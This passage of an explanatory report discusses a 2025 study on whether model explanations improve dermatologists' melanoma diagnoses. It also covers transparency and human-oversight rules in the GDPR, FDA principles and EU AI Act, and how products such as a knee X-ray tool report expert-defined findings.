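The 2025 follow-up found a clearer benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the model's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. The explanation raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain, but one equal to less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. This time the gain was unrelated to experience, though the study measured experience in years rather than by how often the dermatologists used dermoscopy.

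Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. The model was more accurate, participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the explanation the model was most confident about. The 2024 version showed every characteristic it predicted, including doubtful ones. If showing less helped, a shorter explanation may be more useful to a busy doctor than a complete one.

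The researchers also tracked how often dermatologists' eyes paused on each image. With explanations, the average rose from 14.2 to 16.7 pauses when they agreed with the model and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed. Each pause lasted about 0.3 seconds, so an explanation added roughly one second of looking, far less than the time needed to check and correct a list of findings.

The test was easier to interpret than real practice. All the lesions had biopsy results and half were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. The dermatologists had no patient history, and they had already seen each image once without the explanation. A trial with new patients would show whether the 2.8-point gain persists.

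### Legal requirements and products

The main transparency rules do not require AI systems to use named concepts. Borra and colleagues write that the FDA's action plan for AI software and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. Chanda and colleagues state that the GDPR requires users to be able to interpret all algorithm-based decisions. That seems too strong, because the GDPR's article on automated decisions applies to those made solely by automated means, not to advice that a dermatologist can reject. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles under which manufacturers should explain a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and its logic when that information is available.

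The EU AI Act comes closest to describing what a CBM is meant to offer. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override their output. Neither article mentions concepts, so a standard network with clear instructions might meet both requirements. A CBM with leaky concepts could also mislead the people overseeing it. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

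In research on skin cancer, concept explanations are less common than images such as heatmaps. Of the 26 papers with explanations that *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found, 17 used images and 8 used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists. Chanda and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 2 of 29 studies used models that were interpretable by design. They assume that the need for concept labels and a loss of accuracy are among the reasons such models are rare, but paper counts cannot confirm either reason.

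A commercial product can report expert-defined findings without being a CBM. KOALA, IB Lab's FDA-cleared software for knee X-rays, reports joint space narrowing, osteophytes and sclerosis as well as an overall assessment of arthritis. Koh and colleagues' model uses the same kinds of finding, but readers cannot tell from this list whether KOALA derives its assessment from the findings or computes everything separately from the image. A hospital that wants its radiologists to correct findings should ask the manufacturer, because a correction can change the assessment only if the assessment depends on the findings.
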